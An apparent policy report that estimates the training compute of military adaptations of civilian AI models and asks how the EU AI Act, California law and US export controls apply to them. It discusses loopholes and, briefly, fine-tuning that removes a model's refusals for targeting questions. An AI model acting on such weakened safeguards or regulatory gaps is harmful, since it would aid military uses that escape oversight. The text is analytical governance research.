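The estimates for v2 and v3 agree fairly well, but those for v1 differ by a factor of 36. The token estimate for v1 implies that the chips ran at about 1% of their rated speed, probably because the team fed them only one text at a time. It is therefore the better estimate for that model. The token estimate for v2 looks slightly high, because processing 80 million tokens five times in the first stage's 4.5 hours would have needed almost 90% utilisation. The corpus was presumably smaller than 80 million tokens, since the team had cut contents pages and reference lists from the documents.

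For v3, another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, turned the Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, and the team added 300,000 general ones. Including this step, the total time was nearly 72 hours. The EU's cumulative definition would count the operations used to write the questions. If the same four A100s did all the work, they could have performed at most 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, about 1% of the lowest threshold.

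Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so v2 added roughly 0.02% to that. Mistral hasn't published how many tokens it trained its model on. If it was at least one trillion, v3 added no more than about 0.1%.

This fine-tuning improved the model's answers on Army subjects. On 577 questions from West Point and staff-college courses, v3 answered 70% correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral's chatbot built on the same base model. When asked to list the Army's eight principles of sustainment, v3 listed them correctly, while a rival model made up a list. But Meta's Llama 3 8B, without any Army training, scored 73% on the same questions. With so few questions, a three-point difference could be chance, but the result suggests that a newer general model can match an older one that has had this much fine-tuning.

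### EdgeRunner 20B

The largest of the five estimates is for a model that runs on a laptop. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, wanted an assistant that soldiers could use without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites, with ten passes over the data.

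The original model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. If we assume that records averaged 300 tokens, the final run processed 4.8 billion tokens and took about 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The company packed its records into sequences of 4,096 tokens, and even if every record had filled one, the run would have taken only 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Making the data may have taken more compute than training on it. Language models summarised each document, wrote questions and answers about it, then checked them and discarded the failures. If a 70-billion-parameter model read and wrote 2,000 tokens for every record the company kept, that would take 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP, more than four times the central estimate for training.

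FitzGerald and colleagues also did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, most with a single pass. The European Commission's exemption for failed experiments would probably exclude most of these. If all 40 had been as long as the final run, they would have taken about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in total, still well below the threshold.

One of the single-pass runs made about 1.6% more errors than the final model on the largest military test, a difference within the margin of error. The final run used ten passes, so most of its compute may have done very little to reduce errors.

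The company reports that EdgeRunner 20B matches or exceeds GPT-5 on military tasks, with two exceptions. The tests covered four subjects at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, GPT-5 was significantly better in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference. Three of the four tests had fewer than 500 questions, so a tie often means only that the test was too small to detect a difference. For example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the 142 cyber questions at medium effort, but the difference was not statistically significant.

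The result is stronger on the largest test, which has 5,000 questions. EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort. But the company used the same automated process to write the training data and most of the test questions. It removed close matches and had Army officers check the questions, though the shared process could still favour its own model. The company also doesn't report how the unmodified gpt-oss-20b did on the military tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped.

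### Satellite and radar images

Models that interpret images can need even less data. In *MilChat*, two researchers from a university in Ankara adapted Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images (Köksal and Alatan, 2025). They used 101 images of military sites and 200 of civilian areas. They first trained the model on written descriptions of the images, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that mentioned military features only where they were present.

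A generous estimate assumes 5,000 tokens for each image and its description, ten passes of fine-tuning, and ten passes of reinforcement learning with eight attempts per image. That comes to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly all of it for reinforcement learning. If the original model had trained on a trillion tokens, this would be about 0.02% of its training compute.

MilChat found more than 80% of the military sites in its test, and 98% of the images it labelled as military did show military sites. The test set makes these results hard to interpret. Most of its military images were ones that a much larger Qwen model had failed to recognise, so that model was bound to do badly in comparison. The 98% figure also depends on the high share of military sites in the test, which was two thirds of the images. The published scores imply about three false alarms per 100 civilian images, so if an analyst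 searched an area where one image in a thousand showed a missile site, only about 2% of the model's alerts would be correct.

Radar can produce images at night and through cloud, but they look very different from photographs. *SARATR-X* (2024) describes a small model (66 million parameters) for recognising vehicles, ships and aircraft in radar images. Its developers started with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.4 million ordinary photographs, and continued training on 186,600 radar images. The model learned by predicting features of hidden parts of each image, so nobody had to label the images. The developers used eight Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming chips.

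If the model handles each image as 196 patches, one pass over the data takes about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and 1,000 passes would take 1.4 × 10^19. The original training was also small, so if both stages used the same number of passes, the radar training would add about 13% to the original compute, by far the highest share of the five. With more passes over the radar images, an adaptation like this could exceed one third of the original compute. The EU's rule still wouldn't apply, because a model that only recognises objects isn't general-purpose.

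The adapted model correctly identified 76.5% of targets across 25 types, using five labelled examples of each type. The same design without the radar training identified 53%. One of the test's three sources, a set of vehicle images called MSTAR, was also part of the radar training data, so the model may have already seen some of the test images without their labels.

A later experiment, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), tested whether such models recognise the vehicle or the ground around it. On MSTAR, a network that saw only the background named the right vehicle 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. SARATR-X scored only 16.8% when the vehicles appeared in new surroundings, and 26.1% when the experimenters removed the background. They tried only one way of fine-tuning it, and another might do better. But a high score on a standard radar test is clearly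 a poor guide to how a model would perform in a new place.

| Adaptation | Published figures | Main assumptions | Estimated FLOP | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | 13 billion parameters, 100,000 records | 500 tokens per record, three passes | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.015% |
| TRACLM-v3 | 4 A100s for 26 hours | 40% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^19 | 0.1% if the original used a trillion tokens |
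| EdgeRunner 20B | 1.6 million records, ten passes | 300 tokens per record | 1.0 × 10^20 | 0.1% if the original took 10^23 FLOP |
| MilChat | 2 billion parameters, 301 images | 5,000 tokens per example, ten passes of each kind | 2 × 10^18 | 0.02% if the original used a trillion tokens |
| SARATR-X | 66 million parameters, 186,600 images | 1,000 passes | 1.4 × 10^19 | 13% if the original had as many passes |

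### Models in service, with no published scale

Less information is available about the models that armed forces use. Scale AI, an American data company, sells a version of Meta's Llama 3 for planning military and intelligence operations. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) mentions training on a "vast dataset" of military doctrine, humanitarian law and policy, but gives no figures for the amount of data, the model's size or the chips used. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports experimental and operational uses on classified networks.

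The dataset is unlikely to be very large by the standards of AI training. If Scale AI used a 70-billion-parameter version, it would have needed to train on 79 billion tokens to reach even 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a thousand times the amount of text in the Army publications used to train TRACLM.

The quality of Defense Llama is also in dispute. The Intercept (2024) showed an answer from Scale AI's advertising to N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a weapons specialist, who called it "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale AI replied that the advertising image only illustrated the idea of a customised model and didn't represent what the deployed model could do.

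The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers military versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, and has 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026). These versions could be retrained models, which would add to a compute count, or the ordinary models running on secure servers with different instructions, which would not.

The same uncertainty applies to the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen military tenders that named DeepSeek's models and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counts dozens of procurement documents over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products it found had been built, according to The Jerusalem Post.

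Much of this work seems to involve connecting DeepSeek to military data and equipment, which needs no training. Some probably involves fine-tuning. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, judges that the Chinese military is likely prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence work. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, slightly more than the Army's corpus, would take about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

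Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who consider R1 too large for small drones and other autonomous platforms. Other evaluations found that response times were unstable and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

Distillation is one way around the size problem. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that researchers have used American models to train Chinese ones for defence. The fuller text in Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one project, a military cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks. Another team distilled an image model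 so that drones could analyse video after losing contact with their operators. A third ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation at sea.

None of these reports gives a compute figure. The researchers wanted small models for limited hardware, so training them probably took little compute. In the GPT-3.5 project, the teacher would have run on OpenAI's computers.

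### Larger military training runs

Reinforcement learning and continued pre-training on large defence archives would produce much higher compute counts. Both exist, but almost nothing has been published about their scale. FitzGerald and colleagues write that EdgeRunner AI is experimenting with pre-training on its own large military corpus and with reinforcement learning for complex tasks. The Chinese company DataExa sells a military language model and lists the army among its customers, according to China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*.

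Researchers at AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning in simulated air combat. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Llama chose the general approach to jamming enemy radar, and separate learning agents made moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the reward score in the researchers' own simulator by 25% to 31%, which is little evidence of how it would perform on real aircraft. If the agents were separate networks, training them wouldn't count as modifying Llama. Researchers at NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer, have explored a similar use of Llama 2 70B to control simulated forces in training exercises.

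A military project could reach 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 79 billion tokens. A large intelligence agency could plausibly hold that much text in reports, intercepted messages and translations. Reinforcement learning could also reach that total without any archive. In cyber operations, one attempt at a task can be long, because the model runs commands, reads the results and tries again. A million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would take the same model about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP if the developer trained on all of them.

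Cursor's programming models suggest that a company can modify a model using several times its original training compute when it has a reason to. A defence ministry could afford to do the same, and it would have little reason to publish the result. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the small number of public studies on military language models to restrictions on defence work. Projects with published details are therefore probably smaller, on average, than those without.

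## What share of military adaptation falls below every line

Probably about 95% of military adaptation projects so far fall below 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the lowest threshold that normally applies to an ordinary model. This is an estimate, with a plausible range of 80% to more than 99%, because nobody appears to have counted how many civilian models armed forces and their contractors have modified. Measured by compute spent instead of number of projects, the share could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 100%. There is no agreed unit for measuring the share by military importance.

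Here, a project is a change to a civilian model's weights that makes it better at a military, intelligence or weapons-related task. Connecting an unmodified model to military data doesn't count, even if the result is useful.

### Partial counts

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the largest relevant collection, more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover robots, virtual reality and data systems as well as language and image models, and a request doesn't always lead to a finished product. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), chose not to count requests by technique because many give too little detail and others combine several techniques. The number of requests that involved fine-tuning is therefore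 unknown.

Other counts have similar limits. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts contracts and suppliers, not modified models. The Reuters review of Chinese military papers on distillation comes closer to counting modified models. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed more than 60 papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases. But they were looking for examples of distillation, so their total leaves out projects that used other methods or never led to a paper.

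All of these counts cover China. The worldwide number of projects could be in the hundreds or the thousands. A share can still be estimated without that total by asking how often a typical project would reach the threshold.

### The documented cases

All five adaptations with enough published detail for an estimate fall below the threshold. But five is a small sample. Even if 45% of all military adaptations were above the threshold, five chosen at random would all fall below it about one time in twenty.

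The estimates' distance from the threshold is better evidence than the number of cases. The largest central estimate, 10^20 FLOP for EdgeRunner 20B, is about 330 times smaller than the threshold. If compute follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten), the average and spread of the five estimates imply that about one similar project in 200 would reach the threshold. All five would stay below the threshold even if it were ten times lower, so its exact value hardly matters for projects like these.

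Five estimates can't confirm the shape of the curve, and the calculation covers only *similar* projects, which classified programmes may not be.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's model database covers far more models, but it is less informative about military ones than its size suggests. Epoch AI reports that 709 of the 3,731 entries name a base model that someone fine-tuned, and 260 give the compute used for fine-tuning. The documentation doesn't include the distribution of these compute values, so it can't show what share of the 260 falls below 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

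Epoch AI's database does allow a loose upper limit on the share of models that are modifications above the one-third line. If the original model took at least 10^23 FLOP, a modification that uses more than one third of that compute brings the total to at least 1.3 × 10^23. Epoch AI marks 521 models as having used, or possibly having used, 10^23 FLOP or more. As far as Epoch AI can tell, then, no more than 14% of the models in the database could be modifications of this kind. The true figure must be much lower, because the 521 include original models that large companies trained from scratch. The limit isn't useful for fine-tuned models alone, because the database has only 709 of them, and 521 is most of that number.

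Epoch AI's selection criteria also matter, because ordinary fine-tunes rarely meet them. Epoch AI says it aims to include most models that were state-of-the-art, had over 1,000 citations or reached a million monthly users. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The 260 entries with fine-tuning compute would be about a quarter of one percent of that number.

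This selection probably makes fine-tuning look more compute-intensive than it usually is, since notable models tend to come from well-funded developers. If military projects resembled ordinary ones, the share below the threshold would be higher than the database implied. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because Epoch AI lists a model only if reliable documentation shows that it exists, which excludes the military models most likely to have used a lot of compute. The database also has no field for military purpose, so even a full analysis of the 260 values would describe fine-tuning in general.

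### The supply of military data

Most military text collections seem far too small to reach the threshold. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 79 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text as the US Army used for TRACLM. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the developer would need more than 5,000 times as much text as the Army used.

The largest documented text dataset is EdgeRunner AI's, with 1.6 million records. At 300 tokens per record, it contains about 480 million tokens, and a single pass would need 165 times as many to reach the threshold. Ten passes would still fall short by a factor of about 16, and the company's experiments suggest that extra passes add little.

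These datasets consist largely of doctrine, manuals and websites. Intelligence archives could be much larger, and an agency that trained a model on everything it collects wouldn't run short of data. Suppose an agency has 20,000 employees who each write 2,000 tokens of reports on 250 days a year. They would produce 10 billion tokens a year and reach 79 billion in about eight years, not counting intercepted messages. Chinese military writers want to use AI to combine satellite images, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*.

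Video is even more plentiful. If a model divides each image into 1,000 tokens, 79 billion tokens is 79 million images. A hundred drones that each save one frame per second produce that many in about nine days. Most of the frames would be nearly identical, and a developer would soon learn to discard them. Models that run on drones also have far fewer than 70 billion parameters. For a model with 2 billion, the same fleet would need to collect video for most of a year.

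The shortage of data is therefore a good reason to expect contractors and researchers who work with published or unclassified text to use little compute, but not a good reason to expect the same of an intelligence agency.

### What could take a project over the threshold

Reinforcement learning isn't limited by a fixed dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training, which gave better returns on additional compute. A military developer with a good simulator could make the same decision for the same reason.

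The chips needed to perform 3.3 × 10^22 operations are obtainable. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a Chinese military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted them for research with two open models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would perform that many operations in about 60 days. Reinforcement learning would take longer to reach the same count, because generating text uses chips less efficiently and, for ordinary models, may not count under the European Commission's narrower definition. It is unclear whether the laboratory wanted to train the models or only run them.

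Another Chinese unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour isn't the same as an hour on one of these chips, so the request doesn't convert directly into FLOP. But an A100 running at 40% utilisation would reach the threshold in about 74,000 hours. Even if 100 core-hours equalled only one A100-hour, the request would come to 100,000 A100-hours, which is above the threshold.

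A small budget can still pay for a large modification. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the army's requests involved relatively small sums and deadlines of three to six months. A single server could reach the threshold in four months for about $23,000. These requests more plausibly limit the time for collecting data and building a training environment.

Synthetic data could also increase the compute, but the known uses look modest. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts, according to NDTV. Cheung says Chinese military scientists are also collecting the reasoning steps of Western models, which are much longer than plain answers. If a team collected 100,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each and trained a 32-billion-parameter model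 on them three times, the training would take 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A developer could generate a thousand times as much text, but each additional version of the same facts would probably teach the model less.

Secret programmes are the biggest uncertainty because they hold the largest archives and have the most reason to train models on them, but the least reason to disclose it. Even the unclassified record is incomplete. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer available online, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't support comprehensive claims about the Chinese army's use of AI.

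A state that trains its own military model from scratch isn't adapting a civilian one, so its model isn't counted among the adaptations. This seems uncommon for the most capable models. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's best models. If more states did start from scratch, the share of adaptations below the threshold might rise, because the states most likely to make very large modifications would be training their own models instead.

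### An estimate by number of projects

Two assumptions are enough for a rough estimate. Let w be the share of projects that have the data or training environment, and the chips, to reach the threshold. Let x be the share of those projects that actually do. Then:

Share below the threshold = 1 − wx

| Assumption | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects able to reach the threshold (w) | 40% | 20% | 5% |
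| Of those, projects that reach it (x) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| All projects below the threshold | 80% | 95% | 99.5% |

Nobody has measured w or x, so these percentages are judgements. The central value of w reflects the small datasets in the documented cases and the short deadlines in Chinese procurement, with an allowance for secret projects. A low x seems reasonable because many military users want a small model that runs on a laptop or a drone, and extra passes over the same data seem to add little. But Cursor's programming models suggest that a developer with a good supply of scored tasks may continue training well past the threshold, so x could rise quickly as military reinforcement learning spreads.

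The central estimate also applies the strictest normal threshold to every project. Modifiers of larger open models can usually use much more compute before reaching their threshold, about 60 times more if the original model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. This is one reason to think the true share is above 95%. The exceptions are the few original models close to a cumulative threshold, but no documented military project uses one.

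### Why compute and importance give different answers

The share of compute below the threshold depends almost entirely on the largest projects. The five documented adaptations used an average of about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, so a thousand like them would use 3.5 × 10^22, roughly as much as one project at the threshold. Adding one such project to the thousand would leave only about half of the total compute below the threshold. If that project instead used 10^25 FLOP, as a company modifying a leading open model might, the share would be about 0.3%.

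Estimating the share of compute for military adaptation that falls below every line would require knowing whether a few very large projects exist, which governments keep secret. A single undisclosed programme could change the share from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

Military importance is even harder to measure. It could be measured by the number of users, the number of decisions a model influences, or how much better the model does a job than the one it replaced. None of these has to rise with compute. Some techniques studied in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), such as generating several candidate answers and choosing the best, don't have to change any weights, so they may add nothing to a compute count.

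Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar point from the regulator's perspective. They suggest the amount of fine-tuning might predict how much a model's behaviour changes, but say experiments would have to establish the relationship first. They know of no current technique that could guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt one will appear soon.

Most of the important military adaptations so far probably also fall below the threshold, because most adaptations do and compute is a weak guide to importance. But one project that trains a model on a whole intelligence archive could matter more than hundreds of chatbots that answer questions about manuals. No one knows enough to give a reliable percentage.

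### Below the threshold and outside the law

A modification below every compute threshold may still have legal consequences, because the EU AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, separately from the models inside them. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that puts a model into a chatbot and sells it under its own brand. The company is the provider of the system, even if it has done only modest fine-tuning. Conversely, a modification far above every threshold may be outside the law altogether.

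The law firm Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification too small to create a new model. It thinks the rules implicitly hold the original provider responsible, even though that provider didn't make the change. It also warns that nobody may update the model's documentation, although new training data can give the model different biases and risks.

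Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces, whether or not they have modified the system. For example, a contractor that sells a fine-tuned targeting assistant only to an EU defence ministry has no duties under the Act for that system. According to the Act's recitals, the exclusion stops applying if the ministry later gives the system to the police.

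The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so it is unclear whether it covers the duties for general-purpose models. The scientific research exclusion in Article 2(6) mentions "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the military exclusion covers only systems. If so, a contractor that exceeded the one-third threshold and supplied the model to an EU ministry could be required to have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, even though the product built on the model was exempt.

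There are reasonable arguments that the military exclusion should cover models too. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a military exclusion but no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators may not have updated the exclusion's wording when they added that chapter. The Act also says it doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, and a public summary of military training data could reveal what an armed force knows. The wording favours applying the duties to military models, but the Commission seems unlikely to enforce them against a member state's defence ministry.

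This question doesn't arise for many projects, because nobody places the model on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An army that fine-tunes an open model and gives it to its own staff hasn't supplied it commercially, but a contractor that sells the modified model to an army in the EU probably has.

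California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, but it doesn't exempt military models or defence contractors. A contractor that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon would still be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report when it supplied the model for use. If the contractor was large enough to need a safety framework, the framework wouldn't have to cover risks from the government's lawful use. The law firm Goodwin notes that, to protect national security, large developers can also redact the summaries of internal risks they send to the state.

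The exception doesn't mention foreign governments or the states, and it leaves unclear whether a contractor's work for the Pentagon counts as the government's own activity. The US Constitution gives the Pentagon itself stronger protection, because it prevents states from directly regulating federal operations unless Congress allows it. If the Army fine-tuned a frontier model on its own computers, California could not make the Army publish a report.

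Foreign armed forces are beyond the practical reach of all these laws. The AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market, which the Chinese army doesn't do when it trains Llama for its own use in China. Even if the Act did cover such a project, the Commission could not realistically collect a fine, because states generally have immunity in each other's courts for sovereign acts, which include running an army.

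Regulators have more influence over companies than over militaries. Nearly three quarters of the 338 Chinese suppliers that CSET examined reported no state ownership, and Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the army. A private supplier has no state immunity. If it also sold its modified model in the EU, it could become a provider under the AI Act, but the Act places no obligations on it for a model it delivers only to a customer in China.

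## Rules that turn on purpose, capability or developer instead

Export controls depend on who will use a product and what for, so they can reach suppliers that the AI Act and the state laws don't. Other alternatives to counting compute depend on what a model can do or who developed it. ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, is a convenient test case for them. Its fine-tuning probably took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or an hour on eight H100 chips, far below every existing compute threshold.

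### Export controls on military and weapons uses

Most US export controls apply to listed products. Catch-all controls can also apply to unlisted ones, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for certain purposes. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how these controls apply to AI training. The policy concerns training for organisations based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. If someone knows that the resulting model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, they may need a licence to:

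- export advanced chips to a cloud company that will do the training;
- transfer chips that a cloud company already has to this new use;
- provide services or other support for the training, if they are a "US person".

None of these has a minimum amount of compute, so an hour of fine-tuning could require a licence. A company seems to have only a weak argument that ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records are too few to count as training. BIS does describe training in a footnote as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model, but the footnote only explains how training works.

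The policy does require knowledge. According to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, this includes having reason to know, and a company can't escape the rule by refusing to look into obvious warning signs. Two of ChatBIT's six developers worked at Chinese army institutes, and the other four were at civilian universities. The cloud company would have had good reason to ask questions if an institute had rented the chips in its own name, but if one of the universities had rented them, the company would have seen an academic customer who wanted eight chips for an hour.

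The purpose also matters, because the policy covers military intelligence but not military uses in general. ChatBIT may well count as military intelligence because it helps analyse open-source intelligence. A similar chatbot that only answered questions about army logistics might not.

The law firm Miller Chevalier thinks the policy puts cloud companies on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for these purposes, which could let BIS treat a company as having known this. That would make the rule much stronger. But BIS's accompanying advice on checking customers still relies on scale. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, exporters should look more closely at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. That is roughly 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment.

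The policy has little effect on an army that fine-tunes a downloaded model on chips it already owns, because nobody has to export anything or provide a service. BIS can add foreign organisations to its Entity List even if they haven't broken the rules, which restricts their access to American products. This threat probably matters more to a commercial cloud company than to an army. A Chinese military laboratory was still asking suppliers for 16 H100s in May 2025, the month BIS issued the policy, so it presumably expected to get them.

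### Triggers based on capability

The EU already has a capability test alongside its compute threshold, since training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, it must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users.

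A designated provider has systemic-risk duties once the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons. The Commission can adopt further benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities, so the test could later depend less on compute.

ChatBIT would be an unlikely candidate for designation because it was never among the most advanced models. A much better military model would also be an unlikely candidate if it was good at only one job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, would have a similar gap because it defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks.

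A law could instead use a specific dangerous capability as its trigger, such as finding missile sites in satellite images. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) advise caution about such triggers. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. The properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous property gives a developer new duties, the developer has a reason not to look. An army does want to know whether its model works, but it has no reason to share the results with a regulator.

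Testing every modified model would also take a lot of work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023.

A simple test takes little compute. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP to process 5,000 questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each, around 1% of the estimate for ChatBIT's fine-tuning. Expert time is the larger burden. One week of a specialist's time for each of the 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen would add up to about 1,900 person-years. A regulator could test only the most popular models, but it would miss most military models, whose developers may never publish them.

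### Regulation by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, whichever models those companies produce. As an illustration, they describe a law covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of AI models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They say a law could instead count only spending on compute. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper, which doesn't represent government policy.

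They mainly argue that companies change more slowly than models. A compute threshold also requires detailed rules about what to count, and they think new training methods will keep making those rules harder to write. For example, a company might use a large model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the large model's compute counted towards the new model's total. If a deployed model could keep learning from its users, legislators would also have to decide when training ended. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

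Regulating by company avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company could be required to report regularly on any major new capabilities in the models it was training, storing or using. It would also report any decision likely to increase capabilities or risk substantially, whether to release a new model or fine-tune an old one. If OpenAI or Google fine-tuned a model for the Pentagon, the duty could apply even if the training took only an hour.

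The same fine-tuning by an outsider would normally be exempt. The compute for ChatBIT cost around $8, and nothing suggests that its developers spent anything close to $1 billion on general AI models. A defence ministry might spend $1 billion on AI altogether, but spending on drones, radar software and other narrow systems wouldn't count under the definition in the example.

A large company could try to divide its spending between subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in an industry with only five to ten leading American firms. They are less confident about dangerous models from smaller developers, a group that accounts for most of the known military adaptations. They suggest that if such models became common, governments might consider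 restricting who could possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer to this problem.

### Duties to anticipate modification

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, compares three ways of dealing with modified models. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and negligence law. The paper recommends starting with guidance and duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers later if harm from modified models shows a need.

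Rules could require the original developer to test how modifications might make its model more dangerous, as SB 1047 would have done. They could also require it to check customers' identities, watch for fine-tuning on dangerous material and cut off customers who broke the rules. Another proposal is a safety "buffer", where the developer assumes later users will improve the model and sets its safeguards accordingly. One example in the paper would require the developer to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or carry out additional checks before allowing it.

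These measures could work for a closed model. An American company that offered fine-tuning through an API could refuse a Chinese military institute, or notice that the training examples were about military intelligence. But ChatBIT's developers had their own copy of the model's weights and could train it themselves. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the measures are impractical for open models. Meta could have predicted that some army would fine-tune Llama on military text, but it couldn't have prevented this without withholding the weights from everyone.

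A developer with a duty to prevent dangerous modifications may also burden other users by banning all modification, or by storing its customers' data for long periods to show that it is monitoring them. If the law restricted only the original company, the developer could move prohibited fine-tuning to a subsidiary.

For modifiers, Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
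2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the risk is now unacceptable?

A modifier would have duties only if the answers to the first question and at least one of the others were yes. It would have to register, and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

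ChatBIT would probably fail the first question because its original model was small. Suppose an army instead fine-tuned a large model that the rules did cover. The second question would cover training the model to answer targeting questions that the original refused, however little compute the army used. If the army trained the model only on manuals, the safeguards might weaken by accident, as has happened in experiments with ordinary datasets. The second question wouldn't cover that, because the change has to be deliberate or knowing.

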